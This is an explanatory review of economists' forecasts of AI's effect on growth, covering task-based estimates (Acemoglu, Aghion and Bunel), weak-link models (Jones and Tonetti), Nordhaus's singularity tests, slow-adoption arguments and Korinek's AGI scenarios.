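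### How economists get small estimates for the next ten years

Forecasts for the next decade usually estimate the gain in productivity more simply, by multiplying the share of the economy's costs that AI affects by the average saving on those costs. If AI cuts a tenth of the economy's costs by a fifth, productivity rises by 2%.

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known example. By the ratings he uses, current AI could do or help with tasks that make up about 20% of US work by value. He estimates that using AI will be profitable within ten years for about 23% of that work, or a little under 5% of the economy. In early trials, AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour is somewhat more than half of all costs, so the total saving on an affected task is about 15%.

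Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a patient's cough, depend heavily on context, and it may take some time to learn whether they were done well. Allowing for hard tasks lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to about 0.55%.

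AI Frontiers compares the 0.7% with a scenario by Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.7% is a ten-year total and 18% is a yearly rate, so the gap in yearly terms is about 250-fold.

Other economists estimate larger near-term effects from AI. The table uses results that Karger and colleagues collected, and its last column shows the ten-year product each result implies when the share of costs affected is multiplied by the saving on those costs.

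| Estimate | AI's effect | Implied share × saving |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.07 points of TFP growth a year | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Productivity and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 | 1.5% |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth a year | 2.5% to 6% |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) | 0.5 to 1.3 points of TFP growth a year | 5% to 13% |

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's method but dispute his inputs. Their range depends mainly on how much of the exposed work firms can profitably automate and how quickly they adopt AI. The profitable share matters a great deal, but it doesn't account for the whole gap. If firms could profitably automate all of the exposed 20% of work, instead of 23% of it, Acemoglu's figure would rise only to about 0.3 points a year. To reach the middle of Aghion and Bunel's range, AI would also have to affect more kinds of work or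 save more on each.

The OECD, a research body funded mainly by rich countries, estimates each industry's exposure to AI and puts the results into a model of the whole economy. The model includes Baumol's cost disease, which lowers the result, so the OECD's larger estimate must come from a larger share of affected work or larger savings. A later OECD estimate of 0.4 to 1.3 points is less optimistic than it looks, because it measures labour productivity, which rises about one and a half times as much as TFP once firms have invested in more equipment, and because the range is for countries whose workers are highly exposed to AI.

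The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, differs from Acemoglu mostly in looking further ahead. It estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth in the first ten years and about 0.05 in the next forty, the pattern expected if AI raises the level of GDP but not its long-run growth rate.

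The typical economist in the Karger survey expects TFP growth to rise by 0.23 percentage points by the end of the decade. That is about three times Acemoglu's estimate, which gets most of the attention, and close to the bottom of the OECD's range. In the rapid scenario, the forecast is a rise of about 1 point, well inside Aghion and Bunel's range.

None of these estimates could have shown explosive growth. The method multiplies two fractions, so the ten-year gain cannexceed 100%, or about 7% a year, even if AI did all work for free. The method is a good approximation for small changes, so economists who use it are already assuming that the change will be small.

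### How fast the remaining tasks would have to go

If weak links limit growth, one reply is that machines will take over those links too. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that automating the last tasks raises output far more than automating the early ones. An economist who looks at the small gains from automating the first 20% could easily underestimate the gains from the last 20%.

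In Jones and Tonetti's model, explosive growth would require much faster automation than in the past. As long as capital's share of income is steady, income per person grows by about 0.5% a year plus x/(1−σ), where x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, 10% growth requires x to be about 6.7%, and 30% growth requires about 21%. Historically, x has been 1.7% in private business and 4.2% in computer manufacturing.

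At the historical pace, the remaining human tasks would have taken about 40 years to halve. They would have to halve every ten years for 10% growth and every three or four years for 30%. The elasticity matters less than one might think from the earlier table. If it were 0.5, the required rates of decline would still be about 4.8% and 15%.

Some theorists think automation would speed itself up. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, models an economy in which production generates data and data helps machines take over more tasks. The automated share of tasks rises to 100% in the limit, and so does capital's share of income, even though the elasticity is below 1. Aghion and colleagues also let the automated share approach 100%, but in their example capital earns only a third of income. The results differ because machines in the 2026 model improve about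 as fast at newly automated tasks as at those they already do. The paper finds that the outcome changes if the returns to extra data fall too quickly.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects robots that can do general labour about as well as a typical person around 2030, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and energy would be the next limit. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may go on doing some work for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth needs.

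This disagreement is almost entirely about robots, not economics. The blogger argues that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the rest is ordinary hardware engineering. The evidence so far doesn't support that very well. In the simulated humanoid test described in the previous section, the best general-purpose language model failed 39 of 100 attempts, and hardware can't explain those failures because the robot was simulated. Models built specially for robots may do better, and four years is a long time at the current pace of progress, but 2030 still looks early.

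In Jones and Tonetti's data, the pace of automation has slowed slightly since 2000 in private business but risen substantially in software. The data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they contain almost nothing about modern AI.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, mainly objects that a model calibrated on several decades of data can't reflect what the last few years have shown. Coey also objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task together, whereas firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, where it is most profitable. That is a fair description of how firms behave, but they had the same incentive in the past, so the 1.7% already includes whatever they achieved by following it.

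Coey makes two other suggestions about Z, the output of the human tasks. The first is to count AI systems as extra workers, whose numbers grow with investment. That would remove the ceiling on output only for tasks that AI can do, but the dispute is about the tasks it can't. The second is that AI may help people with the bottleneck tasks without replacing them. The ceiling is proportional to Z, so if AI made nurses and electricians twice as productive, the ceiling would double, which would be a large but one-time gain.

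### How easily people and machines can replace each other

A higher elasticity would also weaken the argument, and economists don't know the right value precisely. The published estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite run from 0.3 to 0.7. If machines became infinitely productive in half of the economy, output would rise by 35% with an elasticity of 0.3 and fivefold with 0.7. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 because they consider the estimates upper limits, which is a sensible reason. The newer draft uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor.

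The elasticity also affects whether growth explodes in the first version of Jones and Tonetti's model. They calculate the strength of the feedback loop, and growth explodes when it is above 1. For private business it is 0.95. By their rule of thumb, an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 would raise it to about 1.3. Even then, starting from 2% growth, income would take more than 150 years to become infinite. The choice of elasticity therefore determines the model's predictions for the distant future but changes little before 2050.

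Perhaps no single elasticity is right. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, also treats human and automated tasks as complements, with one fixed elasticity for the whole economy. Its documentation calls this quite simplified, because the real pattern is likely to be much richer and to change over time. People may find ways around a scarce task once it becomes expensive, for instance by buying a product that doesn't need it. That would make the long-run elasticity higher than the one economists measure over a few years. Aghion and colleagues' point about researchers still makes an elasticity above 1 hard to believe for the whole economy, at least with the technology economists have been able to study.

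### Estimates tied to the AI of 2023 and 2024

The small estimates for the next decade also have a weakness, because they describe technology that has already changed. The ratings behind them cover what GPT-4, released in March 2023, could do with some additional software, according to Karger and colleagues' description of the ratings Aghion and Bunel used. Acemoglu's savings come from trials of similar systems. Neither input allows for better AI, so his 0.07 points is best read as an estimate of the effect of firms using the AI of that time for ten years.

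Korinek objects to the division into easy and hard tasks. According to AI Frontiers, he sees difficulty as a continuous scale that AI moves up as developers use more computing power and data. Progress in computer work supports his view, since the strongest models now complete day-long software jobs that would hardly have counted as easy tasks in 2024. Patient care and the skilled trades have changed much less, and health care alone is roughly 18% of US GDP.

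Suppose newer abilities let AI affect 30% of the economy, six times Acemoglu's share, and save 30% of costs there, twice his figure. The ten-year gain would be 9%, or about 0.9 points a year. That would be a faster rise in productivity than the computer boom brought in the late 1990s, but total growth would still be only a little above 3%. Updating the inputs moves Acemoglu's estimate toward Aghion and Bunel's range, but it remains far from explosive growth.

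The national statistics may be starting to show which inputs are better. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a continually updated review, Imas first wrote that the gains from AI in individual workplaces had not yet reached the aggregate figures. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, Imas wrote that the figures were showing signs of AI. One revision is weak evidence, especially since measured productivity fluctuates for many reasons. A gain of a full percentage point a year should become clear in the data within a few years, but a gain of 0.07 points would be too small to detect.

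## Slow adoption, physical limits and the lack of precedent

Weak links would hold growth back even if every firm adopted AI immediately. But when Karger and colleagues asked respondents to explain their forecasts in writing, the reason economists gave most often for expecting only modest growth was that adoption will be slow and uneven. They also cited limits on power and chips, ageing populations, trade conflict, and the fact that no rich country has ever sustained double-digit growth.

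The researchers published some of these explanations in full, including ten passages by economists on GDP and TFP growth. A language model picked them for the quality of their arguments, so they are better evidence of how economists reason than of how common that reasoning is.

### How long new technologies take to pay off

One economist, whose forecast of 3.5% growth for 2025–2029 was well above the median, still pointed out that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity. Many early electric factories simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. AI may follow the same course. Giving staff a chatbot saves them some time, but a firm might save far more by rebuilding its work around AI, which first requires redoing contracts, training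 and lines of responsibility. "Companies don't change that fast," said Martin Baily, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026). In his view, such changes are expensive and risky, and managers don't necessarily understand the technology.

Another economist in the survey wrote that the gains from electrification, cars, personal computers and wireless communication took two to four decades to spread through the economy. Karger and colleagues also cite research by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) on how even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change the whole economy.

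Slow adoption reduces AI's effect on annual growth by spreading the gain over more years. If AI doubled output over 50 years, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. That is close to the gap between the economists' growth forecasts for the late 2040s under rapid and slow AI progress, 3.5% and 2.0%. If the doubling took ten years, it would add about 7 points.

The argument about long lags applies better to the late 2020s than to the late 2040s. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so a lag of two to four decades would put the payoff between 2042 and 2062, a range that includes the survey's second period, 2045–2049. Economists who cite long lags should therefore forecast noticeably faster growth for that period than for 2025–2029. The median overall forecast is 2.5% for both, although a shrinking labour force offsets some of the expected rise in productivity.

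The economist who listed the earlier technologies expected AI to spread faster than those technologies did, because it needs less physical infrastructure and firms can rent it over the internet. The level effect would then mostly be over within 25 years. Another wrote that everything depends on when the adoption phase falls, because growth from 2045 to 2050 will be much lower if that phase ends in 2045 than if it starts then. Economists might therefore forecast low growth for the late 2040s because they expect AI to spread slowly or because they expect it to have finished spreading by then, even though these expectations imply opposite views of the 2030s.

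Current adoption data partly support both sides. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that consumers and firms are taking up AI rapidly and that AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But most firms were still using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. Firms can clearly get access to AI much faster than they could wire a factory for electricity. But reorganising around electricity took decades, and there isn't much evidence yet on how quickly firms are reorganising around AI.

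The comparison with electricity may also fail if AI becomes good enough. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that steam and electricity multiplied human work, whereas a truly intelligent machine would replace human intelligence, which is what makes human labour unique. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles labour productivity, and removing the last pilot makes it infinite. Better AI may also remove some obstacles to adoption. Slow managers and untrained staff delay the use of today's AI, but in the survey's rapid scenario AI can run a company like a highly competent chief executive. A new firm run that way would have nothing to reorganise, though licensing rules and wary customers would still slow it down.

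### Gains that the statistics miss or postpone

Even firms that adopt AI quickly may look unproductive at first, as Chad Syverson pointed out in the Clark Center's 2025 poll. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and co-authors called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. It dips while firms spend on reorganisation that the national accounts don't count as output. Years later the reorganised firms produce more, but the accounts don't count the reorganisation as an input either, so measured productivity rises by more than it should. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted in July that general-purpose technologies typically attract heavy investment before they bring measurable productivity gains.

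One economist in the survey estimated the size of the effect by adjusting the ratio of TFP growth to labour productivity growth, which has historically been about 0.45. Drawing on the model of Brynjolfsson and co-authors, the economist lowered the ratio to 0.4 for the years to 2030 and raised it to 0.5 for 2050. With the economist's own TFP forecast of 1.35%, the correction for the late 2020s is less than 0.2 percentage points.

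An error of that size could hide part of a boom like the one in the late 1990s, but it couldn't hide explosive growth for long. Suppose true output grew by 10% a year while measured output grew by 2%. After three years, a fifth of true output would have to be investment that the statistics miss. By comparison, all recorded private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres is 16.1% of GDP, according to the Harvard economist Jason Furman in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026).

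An economist who forecast only 1.5% growth expected AI to raise GDP, but thought some of its benefits would never show up in GDP. Many uses of ChatGPT involve no extra sale, cheaper medical diagnoses could shrink the value added in medicine, and a rise in AI companies' share prices isn't income. The argument about diagnoses is weaker than it looks, because real GDP adjusts for falling prices, so a diagnosis doesn't count for less when it gets cheaper. But the economist is right about free services, and living standards could therefore grow faster than GDP.

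Many respondents also expected AI's contribution to growth to be counted as capital instead of TFP. Data centres and power plants add to the capital stock, so output per worker can rise while TFP barely moves. This is a good reason to forecast low TFP growth, but not low GDP growth. In the accumulation argument from the first section, machines that build more machines cause very fast growth without any TFP growth.

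### Power plants, chips and robots

Economists who raised physical limits mostly pointed to how long it takes to build things. One wrote, to explain a forecast of little change by 2030, that "power plants and robots need to be built first." According to Karger and colleagues, others argued that growth is limited by supplies of energy and chips, and by the years it takes to build data centres and robot factories.

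An economy growing at 30% a year needs its buildings, machines and electricity supply to grow at about the same rate, unless it learns to get more out of them. If a power plant takes four years to build, the plants opening four years from now must add nearly three times as much capacity as those opening today, and construction must start now, with the resources of a much smaller economy. At 10% growth, the new plants must add only about one and a half times as much. China's economy grew 9.5% a year for four decades, so a country can expand its power stations and factories at nearly 10% a year. Building times are therefore a much stronger argument against 30% growth than against 10%.

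The American economy is already strained by a building programme far smaller than explosive growth would require. Furman puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Carollo and colleagues found that prices have risen for memory chips and other direct inputs, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, have raised headline inflation. Spending on computers and data centres is now 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but other private investment has fallen by 0.7% of GDP since 2023–24, offsetting about half of that increase. Adjusted for costs, non-residential construction outside data centres and power fell by 13% in a year, and construction of factories, which a largely automated economy would need most, fell by 22%.

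Technical progress can loosen some of these limits. Nordhaus points out that the ENIAC, one of the first computers, drew about 150 kilowatts, and on the paper's figures a modern desktop uses about seven trillion times less power per calculation. Computing is the extreme case, however, and steel and cement have improved far less. One economist in the survey put the upper limit to sustainable growth at around 20% a year, because of natural resources, people's capacity to consume and political constraints. Growth at that limit would still count as explosive by the 10% threshold.

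### Ageing, politics and unrest

Respondents with low growth forecasts were more likely than others to mention economic and political headwinds, such as ageing, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change. Ageing is the easiest of these to measure. In the slow scenario, where AI displaces few workers, the economists' median forecast is that 59.2% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62.6% in early 2025. That decline takes about 0.2 percentage points a year off growth.

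Headwinds of this size help explain why the overall forecast is 2.5% rather than 3%, but they are far too small to explain why economists expect 3.5% growth, rather than 10%, from machines that outdo people at most tasks. Ageing would also matter less in such an economy, because a shrinking workforce hurts growth only while machines can't do the work. One economist singled out household robots as potentially transformative because an ageing population will need more carers, while American policy is cutting the supply of immigrants who do much of that work.

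Trade conflict could be especially damaging to AI, because a conflict that cut off imports would directly slow the building of data centres. Furman assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra US investment in data centres and close to 90% of the computers.

Regulation could slow growth more than any of these, because it can create weak links that the technology alone would not. One economist expected rules and public preferences to keep people in some jobs, such as doctor, even in 2050. The same economist thought that no American government could sustain unemployment above 15% to 20%, and that the country would separate income from employment in some form. Under the formula in the previous section, with an elasticity of 0.5, a law that reserved a tenth of the economy for human workers would limit the gain from automating the rest to a tenfold rise in output, which would still allow years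 of very fast growth.

Some economists thought that rapid AI progress might reduce growth. One saw a 10% chance that growth would be −2% or worse in the late 2040s under rapid progress. In that scenario, a few people would receive the gains, consumer spending would collapse and society would not be able to adapt in time. Whether output shrinks depends on what those few people do with their income. If they spend it on more machines, total output can keep growing while most people get poorer.

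Another economist gave −100% growth as the 10th percentile for the late 2040s, citing at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 20% growth as the best case. Answers like this widen the range of forecasts at both ends. They come from people who take very powerful AI seriously, so they aren't reasons to expect ordinary growth.

### The argument from precedent

According to Karger and colleagues' summary, some economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. US output grew by about 17% or more in each year from 1941 to 1943, but war production was putting idle workers and factories to use, and output fell once the war ended. China's decades of fast growth were largely catch-up, whereas a country at the technological frontier has to invent its own improvements, which has always been slow so far.

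Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the probability of events that have never happened, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With fifteen decades since 1870 and no sustained growth explosion, it gives a chance of 1 in 17, or about 6%, for the next decade. The rule is crude and tends to give high estimates because it starts from even odds. But it suggests that the lack of a past explosion can't, on its own, push the probability close to zero. The economists' pooled probability of growth above 10% in the late 2040s is 0.9%, so their estimate must rest partly on other reasons.

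The argument from lack of precedent probably rests on the belief that AI is like electricity and the internet, which kept growth at about 2% without raising it. Anyone who thinks AI is different in kind will not find the past 150 years very informative, because no machine in that time could do most human work.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, the only American panellist in the Clark Center's 2023 poll to disagree that AI would raise growth substantially, proposed using data to test whether a growth explosion is approaching, since it should leave traces in the statistics before it arrives. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) concludes that an explosion is not near. The 2017 draft of the paper sets out the reasoning step by step.

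Nordhaus divides the economy's inputs into information and everything else, mainly labour, energy and materials. As with automated and human tasks in the previous section, the outcome depends on how easily one can replace the other, and growth explodes only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. In a simulation with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth explodes after about 70 years. Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which the simulation reaches when about 80% of income goes to capital.

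| What should happen before an explosion | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | An elasticity close to 1, possibly above or below | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
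| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital, such as computers and software, becomes a larger share of all capital | A rising share, but still far from dominant | Positive |
| Productivity speeds up in industries that use information technology, even if statisticians mismeasure the technology itself | No broad rise by 2014 | Negative |

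Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends into the future. At its recent pace, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate.

The exercise has a weakness as a forecast because it extends trends from before modern AI, and the people it is meant to answer expect AI to break those trends. Growth in Nordhaus's simulation also looks fairly ordinary for decades before it takes off, so a lack of acceleration now is only weak evidence about the distant future. Repeating the tests over time is more useful than treating them as a forecast.

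The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* does this every month, under Brynjolfsson's direction. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for twelve indicators in all. The researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values expected if each indicator had stayed at its 2010 level, then check where the latest year's value falls in that range. A value at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a value between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence.

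In July 2026, six of the twelve indicators were neutral, including output growth, TFP growth and labour productivity growth. Four showed mild evidence and two strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

Even the positive results are weaker than they are labeled. The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have continued upward trends that began long before ChatGPT. Such trends can count as strong evidence because the researchers compare each indicator with its 2010 level. The mild evidence comes from interest rates, electricity generation and the growing weight of computer equipment and software. A construction boom would raise most of these whether or not AI later transforms the economy. Information-processing equipment has also only returned to its share of the early 2000s, and no growth explosion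 followed then.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the ratio of capital to output because theory doesn't clearly predict which way the ratio should move. If machines produced more and more per dollar invested, the ratio would fall, so the slow decline that Nordhaus scored as negative may not be evidence either way.

### Growth over ten thousand years

People who take an explosion seriously often answer the argument from precedent by pointing to a longer history. Davidson's figures, described in the first section, show world growth accelerating over 10,000 years. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer attributed this acceleration to feedback between population and ideas. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later fitted a single equation with random shocks to the whole history of world output, and found that the equation's typical path goes to infinity around the middle of this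 century.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, offered a different mechanism. People prefer to have things now, so they save only if the return is high enough, and this keeps growth slow. If technology made returns high enough, the world's total wealth would limit investment instead of people's impatience, and growth could be far faster. Hanson modelled growth since 10,000 BC and expected the switch around 2150. That is later than the date Nordhaus gets by extrapolating the trend in capital's share of income, although Nordhaus wrote as a sceptic.

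The long historical record is a seriously flawed guide to future growth because population growth drove past growth, and the demographic transition ended that process. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, made this point about Roodman's projection. The participant added that periods of fast or slow acceleration tend to persist, so the recent decades of steady growth should push any projected explosion back by at least 20 to 40 years.

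The long history shows that growth can accelerate and what feedback from output to ideas can do. AI would restore that feedback if machines could take the place of the extra people who once produced more ideas, but economists dispute whether they can. The history gives no independent reason to think that they will.

### What AI has done to output so far

In 2025, AI briefly appeared to be driving most US economic growth. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of its growth. Furman cautioned at the time that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have supported growth elsewhere, perhaps making up about half of the loss.

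Other economists soon lowered the figure much further. Most of the equipment in data centres comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians add an imported chip to investment and then subtract it as an import. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* quotes economists at Goldman Sachs who put the contribution of AI investment to US growth in 2025 at "basically zero".

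Furman's November 2026 estimate lies between the two, much closer to zero. Furman used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to simulate the years since mid-2024 without the surge in data-centre building. The surge made GDP in the third quarter of 2026 only about 0.3% higher, which adds little more than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth over the nine quarters since mid-2024. The effect on GDP is about 0.6% if the stock-market boom that came with the surge is included, because richer shareholders spend more. If the building stopped and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

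Both effects come from spending, and Furman left any productivity gains from AI out of the simulation. He believes a small gain is beginning to appear, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

Economists have disagreed about those signs all year. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the J-curve was turning upwards. It also quoted Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who saw a large contribution from AI because output in the information and communication industries had risen while employment fell. In March, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of 2%. By July, Brynjolfsson's own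 lab was rating labour productivity growth as neutral, with no break from recent levels.

AI was also probably not the main cause of whatever improvement there was. Carollo and colleagues think that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and Joe Brusuelas, chief economist of the consulting firm RSM, credits automation that companies bought during the pandemic labour shortage. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the pickup with that of the 1990s, when rising output contributed most to the acceleration from the first year. This time, falling hours of work still contribute most after three years. If AI were responsible, the industries that use it most should show the largest gains, but they don't.

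The companies investing in AI expect much more. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and analysts expect that to roughly double in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that justifying the rise in investment projected through 2027 would take a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. The gain for the whole economy would be much smaller unless other industries changed as well.

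## Economists who consider explosive growth a real possibility

A small number of economists think that growth of 10% or even 30% a year is a real possibility. Their claims differ greatly in strength. An economist can build a model in which growth explodes without expecting that to happen, or can urge governments to prepare for explosive growth while thinking it unlikely. Estimates that put the odds near 50% are very rare, and the best-known one comes from two AI forecasters.

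### Possible in a model

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, has modeled explosive growth but forecasts a modest effect from AI. His 2018 paper with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones allows for an explosion if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. By Jones and Tonetti's account, however, his estimate with Simon Bunel is only about 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year over the next decade. The AI Frontiers article on the range of forecasts puts Aghion and Bunel on the explosive side, which fits the 2018 model but not their estimate.

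In the latest version of their survey of growth models, Philip Trammell of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia conclude that fully automating production would "robustly" and dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research might not do so on its own. They are less certain that full automation is coming, writing only that recent advances "may herald" it.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, modelled a similar idea in 2001. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of his model, expensive machines at first do only the jobs where they have the biggest advantage over people, and later they do most jobs. Growth then jumps from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson took to be 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a more recent estimate that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. That is an improvement of about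 32% a year, so the model would still give growth near the 30% threshold.

People who build such models don't always believe the results. On its default settings, Epoch AI's model predicts growth of 23% a year in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". They added optional settings to reduce the predicted growth, for instance by making investors uncertain about how far AI will advance.

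### Korinek's 18%

The most cited growth figure from an academic economist in this group is probably 18% a year, from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank the tasks people do by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines move up the ranking as technology improves. Whether machines ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human work, depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be.

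| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Growth rises to about 18% a year; wages rise at first, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | The same, but wages start collapsing in year 3 |
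| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks at once, then progress slows | Wages collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

According to *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025), a collection of published estimates, wages fall by about 85% in the baseline AGI scenario, and output doubles every four years (about 19% annual growth) in the aggressive one. A faster arrival of AGI brings the growth forward without making it much faster.

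The 18% figure depends on the values Korinek and Suh chose for their model. As in the accumulation argument, growth then depends on how productive capital is and how much people reinvest. At today's 40 cents of output per dollar of capital, 18% growth would require a reinvestment rate of about 45%, even before replacing worn-out machines. Western countries reinvest about half that. So the figure assumes more productive capital, much more saving, or some of both.

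Korinek and Suh also examine what could stop the growth. If production needs a fixed supply of minerals or land that earns a tenth of all income, accumulating capital alone cannot sustain growth forever. But by their formula, the return on capital halves only after the combined stock of machines and workers has grown about a thousandfold, which would take more than 40 years at 18% a year. Societies might also reserve some work for people, such as the jobs of priests, judges and lawmakers, which Korinek has called "nostalgic jobs". In one simulation, a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, and eventually gives up almost all the output that the economy could have produced.

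Korinek gave rough odds for these futures in an article that the IMF published in December 2023. He was "highly uncertain", but gave more than a 10% chance to each of three scenarios, including AGI in five years and AGI in 20 years. Together, those two imply a chance of more than 20% that AI will be able to do all human work by 2043. The growth would follow only if the model is also right about what happens after AGI. Still, Korinek's odds are well above those implied by the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed, who gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average and forecast growth of only about 3.5% in it.

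The September 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues do not include probabilities. Korinek now also works for Anthropic, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes him as expecting the next year or two to show how fast AI is improving and spreading. Anthropic has an obvious interest in high expectations for AI, so readers may want to discount its scenarios a little. But Korinek was already writing about explosive growth in 2020, and the company's paper is in some ways more cautious than his academic work, since it leaves out robots and most of the feedback from research.

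### What Charles Jones has said in 2026

Jones, a leading growth theorist, argues both sides more than anyone else in this group. In a Stanford podcast interview published by McDowell (2026) in June, he described an acceleration and "business as usual" as two extremes and said he goes back and forth between them. He said the acceleration story is popular in Silicon Valley and the "business as usual" story is familiar to economists who study growth.

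He doubted that growth would be much faster within three to five years, but saw no reason why it couldn't be over the next 25. He also said that in many of his simulations growth reaches 30% a year or more, but so gradually that nobody would notice much for about 75 years. He wrote "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" in his slides for a Stanford reunion in May.

Jones has also changed his mind about the 2% trend, which is the starting point of his own article. He said that for most of his career, extending the trend of the past 150 years by another 30 had been a good guide to the future, but he no longer thinks it is. In his May slides, however, the version of his model that continues past patterns of automation leaves people only about 15% richer in 2060 than the old trend would. The next 30 years would look very different from the trend only if something closer to the fast version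 happened.

Summaries of Jones's work can therefore reach opposite conclusions. The managing editor of the journal that published his article concluded from it, on Conversable Economist, that there are strong reasons to expect a modest effect on growth for a decade or two. That is a fair reading for the years to about 2045, but it would be just as fair to quote Jones as expecting explosive growth in the second half of the century.

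### Worth preparing for

Jones ends his slides by urging people to use the intervening years to prepare, partly because he expects harm to come sooner than very fast growth. An economy needs nearly all its weak links automated before it can grow that fast, but an attacker needs to break only one of them, such as the power grid. He told the podcast that he was probably more worried about this than he had been a year earlier.

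In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who think transformative AI could come within years. He acknowledges that such predictions are deeply uncertain, but argues that economists should analyse the consequences because they would be so large. Even an economist who gave explosive growth a 2% chance could accept that argument. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek presents the four scenarios as situations that policy might have to handle. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI.

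The broadest support for preparation comes from an open letter of July 2026, apparently the same appeal that ABC News reported. More than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed it, including Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to prioritise research and build guardrails before AI brings a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution".

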